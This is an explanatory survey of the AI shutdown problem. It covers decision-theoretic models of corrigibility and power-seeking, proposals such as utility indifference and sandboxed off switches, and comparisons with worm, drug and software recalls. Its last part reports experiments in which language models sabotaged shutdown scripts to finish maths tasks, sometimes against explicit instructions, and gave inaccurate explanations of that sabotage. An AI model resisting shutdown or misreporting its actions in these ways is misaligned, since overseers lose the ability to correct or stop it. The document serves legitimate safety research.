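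Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility requires more than accepting shutdown. A corrigible agent doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken, and it preserves the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds other systems. To study part of this problem, they used a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal goal, with value *U*<sub>N</sub>, if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown goal, with value *U*<sub>S</sub>, if somebody does.

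The difficulty is choosing how much value the agent should place on shutdown. If normal work is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 20, an agent facing a 10% chance of being shut down would give up as much as 8 to prevent it. If shutdown is worth 150, the agent gains by getting somebody to press the shutdown button, and it might deliberately cause harm to make that happen. Setting the value at exactly 100 removes both motives, but only until the value the agent expects from normal work changes.

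Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a way to keep the two values equal. His *Utility indifference* (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A very intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's value after a press is *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*), where *a* is the agent's earlier action and

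*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*]

The first term compensates the agent for the work it loses. The second cancels any value it expects from shutdown itself. So whatever the agent does beforehand, it expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button. It will shut down when the button is pressed, and it won't give up any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

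The same indifference leaves the agent with no motive to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software to control building machinery. The project is worth 100 without a stop function and 99 with one, because a stop function takes time to write. If somebody pressed the button and the machinery kept going, the result would be terrible by the standard of the shutdown goal. But the correction *f* fully compensates the agent for that result, so the agent compares 100 with 99 and leaves the stop function out. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this however small the gain and however terrible the result. Until somebody presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody ever would.

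The agent can also have a motive to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches the toss. Now suppose it can build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10. Because of the correction, the agent would also expect 10 after a press. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

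Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. They added that even defining shutdown is hard for an agent with projects under way. An agent constructing a building, for example, might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

How much this matters depends on how many goals favour staying on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical answer. They used a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves from one state of the world to another by acting and collects a reward in each state. They defined the agent's power in a state *s* as

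Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards. E is the average over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states. A state therefore gives the agent power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

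Shutting down is usually not an agent's best choice, because it rules out every other state. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to one of three other states, and must stay wherever it goes. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result. Roughly, if choice A keeps open a copy of every option that choice B would keep open, then A is optimal under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as B. They concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

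The theorem shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if its goal is not unusual, but not how likely people are to build such an agent, because developers don't assign rewards at random. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many other ways of assigning its rewards would have kept it running.

Thorstad tests the counting argument with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards now favour going to Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. Turner and colleagues also suggested that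 optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they offered this only as a conjecture.

Training doesn't necessarily produce optimal agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume instead that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove that such an agent is likely to carry on when it can choose between shutting down and carrying on in an unfamiliar situation. Their proof treats all the goals that fit the training as equally likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls this assumption implausible because trained models do apply what they have learned to new situations.

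### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats shutdown as an engineering problem for decision theorists. He asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show that, under some conditions weaker than maximising expected value, an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

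An agent could escape this result by having no preference either way, but it is hard for such an agent to be useful. Thornley considers an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It prefers a short run with four facts to a short run with three, so it must also prefer a short run with four to a long run with two. It can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. In the other 30, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

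The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that, given any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might have no preference between two careers and still have none after one of them offers slightly better pay, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would take the better pay. Thornley calls this persistent lack of preference a *preferential gap*. He proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two *trajectories* (full sequences of states and actions in a run) of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of equal length, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

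Thornley adds a rule called Timestep Dominance, which he explains in the comments on *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post. The rule makes an agent compare its options separately for each time at which shutdown might happen. Suppose an agent can produce 1 unit of value today and 2 tomorrow, and there is a 90% chance that people will shut it down tonight. If it spends today blocking the button, it produces nothing today but cuts the chance of shutdown tonight to 10%. The outcomes are:

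| | Shutdown tonight | Shutdown tomorrow night | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected value would block the button, because blocking makes the longer run more likely. That is the only advantage of blocking, and Timestep Dominance does not take it into account. An agent that followed this rule would leave the button alone, because leaving it alone is better by 1 whenever shutdown comes.

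*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* objects that an agent may find a way around the gaps in its preferences. Suppose it prefers outcome A to outcome B, both with the button unpressed, and has no preference between either of them and an outcome in which somebody presses the button. It could cause a press in cases where things were going badly and prevent a press in an equal number of other cases, steering those towards A. The total chance of a press would stay the same, but people would no longer control when it happened. Thornley replies that resisting shutdown uses up resources, so Timestep Dominance already rules it out, and that this kind of manoeuvre can't overturn a preference the agent already has. His reply is persuasive where resistance does use up resources, but if blocking the button used none, Timestep Dominance would give the agent no reason to leave it alone.

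Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave roughly this way in simple grid puzzles. Such an agent also performs worse, because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out, it will choose a short run as readily as a long one in which it could achieve far more.

### A system that switches itself off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers making shutdown an AI's main goal. The AI would pursue its second goal, useful work, only if it couldn't shut itself down. *S* would then exceed *V* in the earlier inequality, so disabling the switch would make the AI worse off.

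The off switch has to be within reach of a dangerous system but not a weak one. Conitzer's solution is to put the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with the switch between the inner and outer ones. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability lets the AI escape it. If developers were worried about unrestricted web access, for example, they could create a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visited it. An AI that gained access to the web could then visit the site and immediately achieve its main goal, which is to be shut down.

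Conitzer sketches a proof that, under some strong assumptions, this setup would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. Conitzer assumes that any AI with dangerous abilities has a weaker predecessor that can already escape from the inner sandbox, and that developers test this predecessor before they build anything stronger. The proof also requires that the predecessor press the button at once and that the developers then stop making stronger systems.

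The assumption about developers may be the weakest, because after a shutdown they would have strong commercial reasons to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Another danger is that people might rely on an AI for years before it found a way to switch itself off.

A more direct objection is that an AI whose goal is shutdown might threaten or deceive people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's earlier version of the proposal, argues that this problem is not so serious. Conitzer would ensure that any AI capable of manipulating people can reach the switch without manipulating them. That requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability, which Conitzer admits they may fail to do.

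### Whether a program could check for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can reliably check in advance whether a system will do harm. Developers might otherwise use such a check to avoid the question of the system's motives. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of telling whether a given program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can solve it for every program and input.

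The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could correctly report, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. So the checker can't exist.

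The proof is valid, but it is about a checker that works for every possible program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, especially one designed to make the proof possible. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers verify restricted kinds of software in fields such as train scheduling. A checker could also approve only the programs it can prove safe and block the rest. It would block many harmless programs, but the theorem rules out only a checker that is always right.

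Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They think a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would need to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish what a useful machine requires. A large practical obstacle to verification is that nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a proof about an agent with internet access.

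The theorem is even less relevant to shutdown, because people can cut a program's power without predicting everything it will do. Ordinary software is subject to the same limit, and people switch it off all the time.

### From ideal agents to trained models

Formal models are useful for finding flaws in safeguards. Soares and colleagues showed that an indifferent agent would neglect its shutdown button, without building such an agent. A theorem can also guide the search for solutions, as Thornley's did by pointing to incomplete preferences. But a theorem about agents that meet certain conditions can't show how many real systems meet those conditions.

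It is not clear that trained language models follow a rule such as maximising expected value. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most of them, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Turner has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites that argument, treats it as an open question whether frontier models internally represent shutdown as a cost. A language model's instructions also compete with everything else it has learned. Conitzer gives the example of an AI whose main goal is shutdown but whose earlier training taught it to complete every objective. Such an AI might delay shutdown until it had finished its other work.

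Thornley's theorems can apply to an agent that behaves as if it had stable preferences, even if it has no wants in the human sense. Commercial pressure may push models toward behaving this way, since companies that sell agents want them to pursue long tasks consistently. A model could also resist shutdown without weighing its options, for instance because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of obstacles.

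Experiments could help distinguish these possibilities. If the inequality *pV* > *c* describes a model well, the model should resist more often when shutdown is more likely or the unfinished work is worth more, and less often when resisting has greater drawbacks. If its behaviour hardly changes with those quantities but changes a lot with the wording of its instructions, it probably isn't much like the agents in the theorems. It might still resist shutdown, but developers would need to look for the cause in its training.

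## Comparisons with computer worms, drug recalls and emergency stops

The formal models concern agents that may never be built. There is far more evidence about whether people can withdraw something that has already spread, because they have spent decades trying to recall faulty products and remove malicious software. But it is easy to pick an example that suits either side of the argument, such as a factory press that stops when somebody hits a red button or a computer worm from 2008 that is still spreading in 2026.

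Five questions help to decide which examples resemble a particular AI system:

1. How many copies exist?
2. Can people find each copy?
3. Does one party command them all?
4. Does the thing adapt when people try to remove it?
5. Who loses when it stops?

The fourth question covers the closest historical parallel to shutdown resistance, although in the cases below only people did any adapting. The fifth is about dependence.

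### Computer worms

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, many at universities and government laboratories. By the next morning it had infected thousands. The usual figure of 6,000 is little more than a guess, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an official investigation for the US Congress. Somebody at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated that 10% of its machines were infected, and the press apparently applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections.

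Most sites had removed the worm within two days. According to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures before dawn, and others at Purdue and MIT worked out much of the rest during the day. They shared their results over the network the worm was attacking, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, so the repairs couldn't reach them, and one early warning took more than 24 hours to get through. Nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole, and GAO found that users didn't know whom to tell.

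The worm was also easy to notice because copies piled up on the same machines until the machines slowed down or crashed. Experts told GAO that a slightly better program could have stayed hidden for weeks. Nobody released an improved version, and monitors recorded the last attempts at infection in early December.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected as many as 15 million machines, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but many people hadn't installed it. The worm created a *botnet*, a network of infected computers that follow commands from whoever controls them. Every day, each machine used a formula to pick 250 web domains and checked them for commands. The worm's author needed to register only one of these domains to send commands, so cutting the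 author off meant blocking all 250.

Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group, which used the worm's own formula to predict its domains and took them before the worm's author could. Piscitello (2010) reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that the worm's author responded with a new version, which researchers found in February 2009. It chose from 50,000 domains a day, spread over 110 domain endings such as .com, and let infected machines pass files directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking in more than 100 countries, and some national registries wouldn't block a name without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking domains "does not scale," because a longer list brings in more organisations and more chances of a mistake.

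The group still managed to cut the worm's author off from most of the botnet. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 members, reports that they considered this their biggest success and the millions of computers that remained infected their biggest failure.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how quickly the infection disappeared in 62 countries. After the peak, the number of infected machines in a country fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

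machines(*t*) = *H* × e<sup>−γ(*t* − *t*<sub>P</sub>)</sup>

Here *H* is the number at the peak, *t*<sub>P</sub> is the week of the peak and γ is the rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009 per week, a fall of about 37% a year. At that rate, cleaning half the machines takes about 18 months, and cleaning 99% takes almost ten years. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken over the worm's domains.

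Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these made a difference. Internet providers may have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. The infected machines were also difficult to count, because one machine can use several internet addresses in turn. Over six weeks in late 2014, monitoring servers recorded 12 million addresses trying to reach Conficker's domains, many times the number of infected machines.

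Conficker adapted only while its author could still update it. It has been abandoned and unchanged for most of the time it has existed, yet people still haven't got rid of it. An AI system that spread as widely could therefore be very hard to recall even if it never responded to anything people did.

The Conficker worm survives partly because some of the computers it infects are hard to replace. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, Carhart and Hoff (2026) draw on their work for Dragos, which handles security incidents in factories, utilities and other industrial sites. They report that Conficker is still spreading at these sites, on machines that may be decades old. Carhart's blog post about the paper, *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), adds that finding 10 to 70 different worms in one industrial network is not unusual.

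Cleaning such a machine may mean stopping the process it controls, and a plant may allow that only once or twice a year, if at all. The supplier's contract may also forbid changes to the software. A badly planned clean-up can do more harm than the worm, so one of the three options Carhart and Hoff discuss is to leave the infection in place and formally record the risk. A stray AI agent could be just as hard to remove if, like Conficker, it occupied a computer the plant depends on, even if nobody there depended on the agent itself.

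### A worm with an off switch

The third worm, WannaCry, had something close to a global off switch. It was *ransomware*, which locks people's files and demands payment to release them. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017. In England it affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports 6,912 recorded cancellations of appointments and operations, and an estimated total of about 19,000.

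Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact the same unregistered web domain before locking any files, and went ahead only if it got no answer. That evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the domain to track the worm, and copies all over the world stopped locking files. He didn't have to find the copies or get permission from the machines' owners.

The WannaCry shutdown is probably the best precedent for Vermeer's "almost impossible" global cutoff, but it worked only because whoever wrote the worm had included a check for the domain. The check also needed an internet connection. Isolating a network is a standard method of containment, but it stops copies of the worm from getting an answer from the domain, so WannaCry continues to spread on isolated industrial networks, as Carhart and Hoff point out.

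The copies that did get an answer from the domain stayed on the computers they had infected, so in the terms used for AI systems, Hutchins had achieved a shutdown without a recall. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials identified a further 92 health service organisations whose computers were contacting the domain, although the National Audit Office notes that some may have been doing so as part of their own security work.

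The developer of an open-weight model could put a similar check in the software it distributes with the weights, but a user could delete the check and still run the model.

A computer worm is small enough to run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. The largest open-weight AI models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive processors, so a copy can run in fewer places and is harder to hide. However, people download a model because they want it, whereas most people with a worm on their computer would be glad to lose it. Anyone trying to recall an open-weight model would have to find the people who have copies and overcome their objections.

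### Recalling drugs and cars

Recalls of ordinary products also have to reach items held by many people, but the law and the public usually support them. A drug recall begins when a manufacturer or regulator finds a defect, often through complaints, inspections or tests. The manufacturer works out which batches have the defect and traces them through its shipping records. It tells wholesalers and pharmacies to stop selling those batches and return or destroy them, and if the danger is serious, it warns patients too. It then checks whether the people it contacted received the message and acted on it.

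The US Food and Drug Administration ends a recall when it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts, even if some pills have not been returned. Pharmacies usually know which drug a patient took home, but often not which batch it came from.

Cars are easier to trace, because each has an identification number and governments register the owners. The manufacturer writes to the owners and offers a free repair, but the owners still have to bring in the car. In the United States, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of recalled cars get the repair, and the rate is lower for older ones. Recalls of household goods are much less effective. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had dealt with about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers had already taken home. Most of the products dealt with were still in warehouses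 or shops, and the EU would call removing them withdrawal rather than recall.

Some American politicians, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, have proposed drug regulation as a model for AI. The entrepreneur Faisal Hoque argues against this in Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*, from March 2026, and gives three differences:

- Bringing a drug to market costs $1.1 billion on average, so regulators have only a limited number of companies to watch. People can build or adapt a capable AI model for far less.
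- A drug is a physical product that has to pass through factories and distributors. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and send them abroad, and "once it is in the wild, it stays in the wild."
- Drug trials take years, while AI companies release new models within weeks, so a model could be obsolete before a regulator had finished assessing it.

The first and third differences are mainly reasons why it would be hard to approve AI models in advance. Only the second is directly about recall, and it applies to open-weight models and stolen weights but not to hosted models. A provider can withdraw a hosted model more completely than any company can recall a drug, because customers don't have a supply of it at home. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, it didn't need customers to read a notice or return anything.

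Hoque anticipates part of this reply, pointing out that companies can copy a hosted model's abilities by *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Withdrawing Claude would not remove the models they trained. But a drug company that recalls its own pills doesn't remove a competitor's imitation either. Withdrawing a model may be enough if the problem is a defect, such as giving dangerous medical advice, but it achieves much less if the danger is an ability that other models have learned from it.

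Open-weight models are in one respect worse than Hoque suggests, because model weights don't wear out. An incomplete drug recall matters less over time, as people finish their pills or the pills expire. Even Conficker declines as old computers break down, but the owner of a file of model weights can move it to a new computer. The best hope is probably that people lose interest in old models when better ones appear, though that would reduce the use of the old weights without removing them.

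Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) is much more favourable to recalls. It proposes them for AI companion bots, which it treats as a public health problem, especially for children, and cites the car and drug industries as precedents. Part of its case is political, since bills to restrict these bots often meet resistance as "bans." Hoque's objection doesn't apply to hosted bots, because the company that receives the recall order also runs the servers, but it would still apply to a bot that somebody had built on downloaded weights.

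### Emergency stops in factories and markets

The emergency stop button on a factory machine is the most reassuring comparison. Under the international standard, the button must work at all times and override the machine's other controls. Releasing it must not restart the machine, so somebody has to restart it separately. Some machines lose power at once, while others brake before losing power because cutting it immediately would leave heavy parts moving.

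A provider can build something like a factory's emergency stop for a hosted model, but engineers usually want a failed program to restart automatically, whereas a factory stop holds until a person decides otherwise. A factory worker can also see the danger, such as a sleeve caught in a machine, while people who run software may have only a few minutes to work out what is wrong from indirect signs.

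Automated trading is therefore a closer comparison. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, began using new software meant for eight servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one. That server still contained a trading function the firm had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders activated it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later reported that in about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

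Knight owned all eight servers and knew where they were, and the software did nothing to stay on, but the staff did not understand the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse. Knight had no written procedure telling its staff when to disconnect the system from the market. Wiener had warned of this situation in 1960, in which people can switch a machine off but learn too late that they should.

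EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which means being able to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders in any market. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. If it can't, it may have to choose between cancelling every order and guessing which ones to cancel.

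The function can't reverse completed trades. When Knight's system stopped, the firm still held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it hadn't meant to sell. A similar switch on an AI agent wouldn't undo the actions the agent had already completed, as with the freight agent's trucks.

### A central command that stopped working

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, had more control over its software than a car manufacturer has over its cars, because it could update the copies on its customers' computers over the internet. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then.

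Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't received it yet, but did little for most of those that had. They crashed again whenever they started, usually before they could download the correction. For many of them, somebody had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the bad file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, and some organisations stored their keys on computers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike announced on 25 July that more than 97% of the computers running its software were back online. Delta Air Lines alone had cancelled about 7,000 flights.

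No copy resisted, and CrowdStrike had a good idea of where they all were. The company lost control because the fault disabled the channel it would have used to send the repair. A developer could have the same problem with AI software on customers' own machines, such as robots or office computers, even if it had promised it could switch off every copy remotely.

### How well the comparisons fit

The table lists short answers to the five questions for each comparison, and the number that match the answers for each of three kinds of AI system. The answers for the self-copying agent assume it has left its developer's servers, adapts to avoid removal and does work that nobody relies on. Experiments are needed to determine whether current agents can leave those servers and adapt in this way. The CrowdStrike answers describe the computers after they had crashed.

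| | Many copies? | Can people find each one? | One party in command? | Adapts? | Do users lose? | Match with hosted model | Match with open-weight model | Match with self-copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hosted model* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | – | – |
| *Open-weight model* | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | – | – | – |
| *Self-copying agent* | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | – | – | – |
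| Morris worm | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conficker | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| WannaCry | Yes | No | No | No | No | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Drug recall | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Car recall | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Factory stop | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Automated trading | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 | 4 | 2 |

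The counts are crude because they weight every question equally and some of the answers are debatable, but they are enough to rule out some common arguments. Conficker is good evidence for people who doubt that a self-copying agent could be stopped, but it has almost no bearing on whether a company could switch off a chatbot on its own servers. The factory stop supports the view that a deployed system can be switched off, but only for hosted models. Automated trading also supports that view, although Knight took 45 minutes to stop its system despite having every means of doing so.

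Drug recalls match open-weight models on all five questions, which counts against Hoque's claim that the two are fundamentally different. But he is right that they differ in whether the remaining copies run out, which the questions don't cover, so the comparison supports those who doubt that recall is feasible. Car recalls support the view that it is feasible, provided that somebody keeps a register of owners, and nobody keeps one for downloaded weights. The CrowdStrike case supports the doubters, even though the software was passive and customers wanted the repair.

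One person stopped copies of WannaCry around the world in an evening, but other copies are still spreading nine years later, so the case supports both sides of the argument. The Morris worm is the most encouraging of the three, but it is also the least like anything that could happen now, because it attacked a network of 60,000 computers where many of the experts already knew one another.

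## Experiments on whether language models resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave several language models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Although nobody had told it to stay on, OpenAI's o3, the company's most capable model at the time, sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs and carried on with the maths.

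The formal models roughly predict that an agent that cares only about finishing its task would avoid being shut down. But a language model might also avoid shutdown because it misunderstood what people wanted, and much of the debate since then has been about how to tell which explanation is correct.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes Palisade's first tests. The model requested problems one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that its computer would shut down, leaving the remaining problems unsolved. The model could allow the shutdown, or interfere with the shutdown program and finish the problems.

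The researchers then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down." Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the program in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 3 never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Palisade's full paper, published in 2026, covers thirteen models. Thorstad examines it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow shutdown. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if that interrupted its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when they added that this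 instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction."

In Palisade's 2025 tests, an instruction to allow shutdown worked worse in the *system prompt*, where developers give a model standing instructions, than in a user's message. OpenAI trains its models to put the system prompt ahead of anything a user writes, so the instruction should have worked better there, and the researchers could not explain why it didn't.

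In another version, Schlatter and colleagues warned the model that the computer held the only copy of it and that it would "never run again" after a shutdown. Every model they tried this on resisted substantially more often. That looks like self-preservation, although the researchers thought the models had probably realised that such an unlikely story was fiction.

When the researchers asked models to explain their behaviour, many acknowledged the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. Others said they were following an instruction to override the shutdown, although their instructions were to allow it. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

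### Whether the instructions conflicted

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The user had told the models to finish the maths and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times, counting the model as complying only if it immediately took the step that triggered the shutdown.

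| What the model learned about shutdown | Complied |
|---|---|
| Only the notice, partway through the task | 7% |
| An advance instruction to comply with any such notice | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that this came before all other instructions and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| A request to shut down after it had finished the task | 100% |

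Gemini failed to comply in the other 93% of runs behind the first figure, but saving its results or handing in its answers early counted as failure, as well as sabotaging the shutdown. In a third of the failures, Gemini's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

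A commenter on Palisade's post suggested a related cause. Reasoning models get much of their training on problems that a program can grade automatically, and the commenter suspected that they act as if they were still being graded. The commenter rewrote the instructions to say, in effect, that once a shutdown notice arrived, the points came from shutting down. The number of runs in which the models avoided shutdown fell to 0 in 100 for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model. With a line much like the "never run again" warning added, no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. The commenter had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the best evidence that the wording works more generally.

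Palisade's researchers have since said they largely agree with DeepMind about the cause. They attribute the behaviour mostly to something like a drive to complete tasks and say they never claimed the models had a general survival drive. They were a little less definite in their 2025 post, where they said the "never run again" result suggested "survival-oriented behavior" in some circumstances.

Palisade disagrees that clear instructions solve the problem. Some models still resisted when Palisade told them that shutdown takes precedence over everything else. Palisade also argues that anyone who tries enough wordings will find one that removes a particular behaviour, so finding one doesn't show much. The same is true of wordings that produce a behaviour, but Palisade says it saw resistance in about the second setup it tried, which suggests it didn't have to search through many.

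The original instruction was also fairly clear. If a teacher told a student to take a maths quiz and to give up the pen if somebody came for it, the student would hardly hide the pen. Perez argues more generally that an instruction, however firm, is "only another consideration the model weighs." A developer who uses instructions to keep a model interruptible therefore depends on the model to weigh them correctly every time.

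A critic of the DeepMind analysis argued that it missed the interesting part of the result, which was that a model may work out that staying on would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can then prohibit harmful shortcuts one at a time, the critic argued, but they can't list them all in advance. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the present task differs from avoiding it in general as a result of training, and that the first was enough to explain everything in the experiment. The critic thought the first kind of reasoning would turn into the second as models reasoned more deeply about more tasks, but the maths test can't show whether it would.

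Both sides of this exchange accept Palisade's main finding that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, in some cases despite an instruction to allow it. Most of the evidence for a survival drive has not held up. The models complied fully when the task was already done, as the inequality *pV* > *c* would predict, since no unfinished work remained to protect. But small changes in wording also changed their behaviour a great deal, which the inequality doesn't predict.

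Language models have also resisted shutdown on tasks other than maths problems. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room that contained a shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the physical result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance in the simulation but didn't eliminate it.

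### Blackmail at a fictional company

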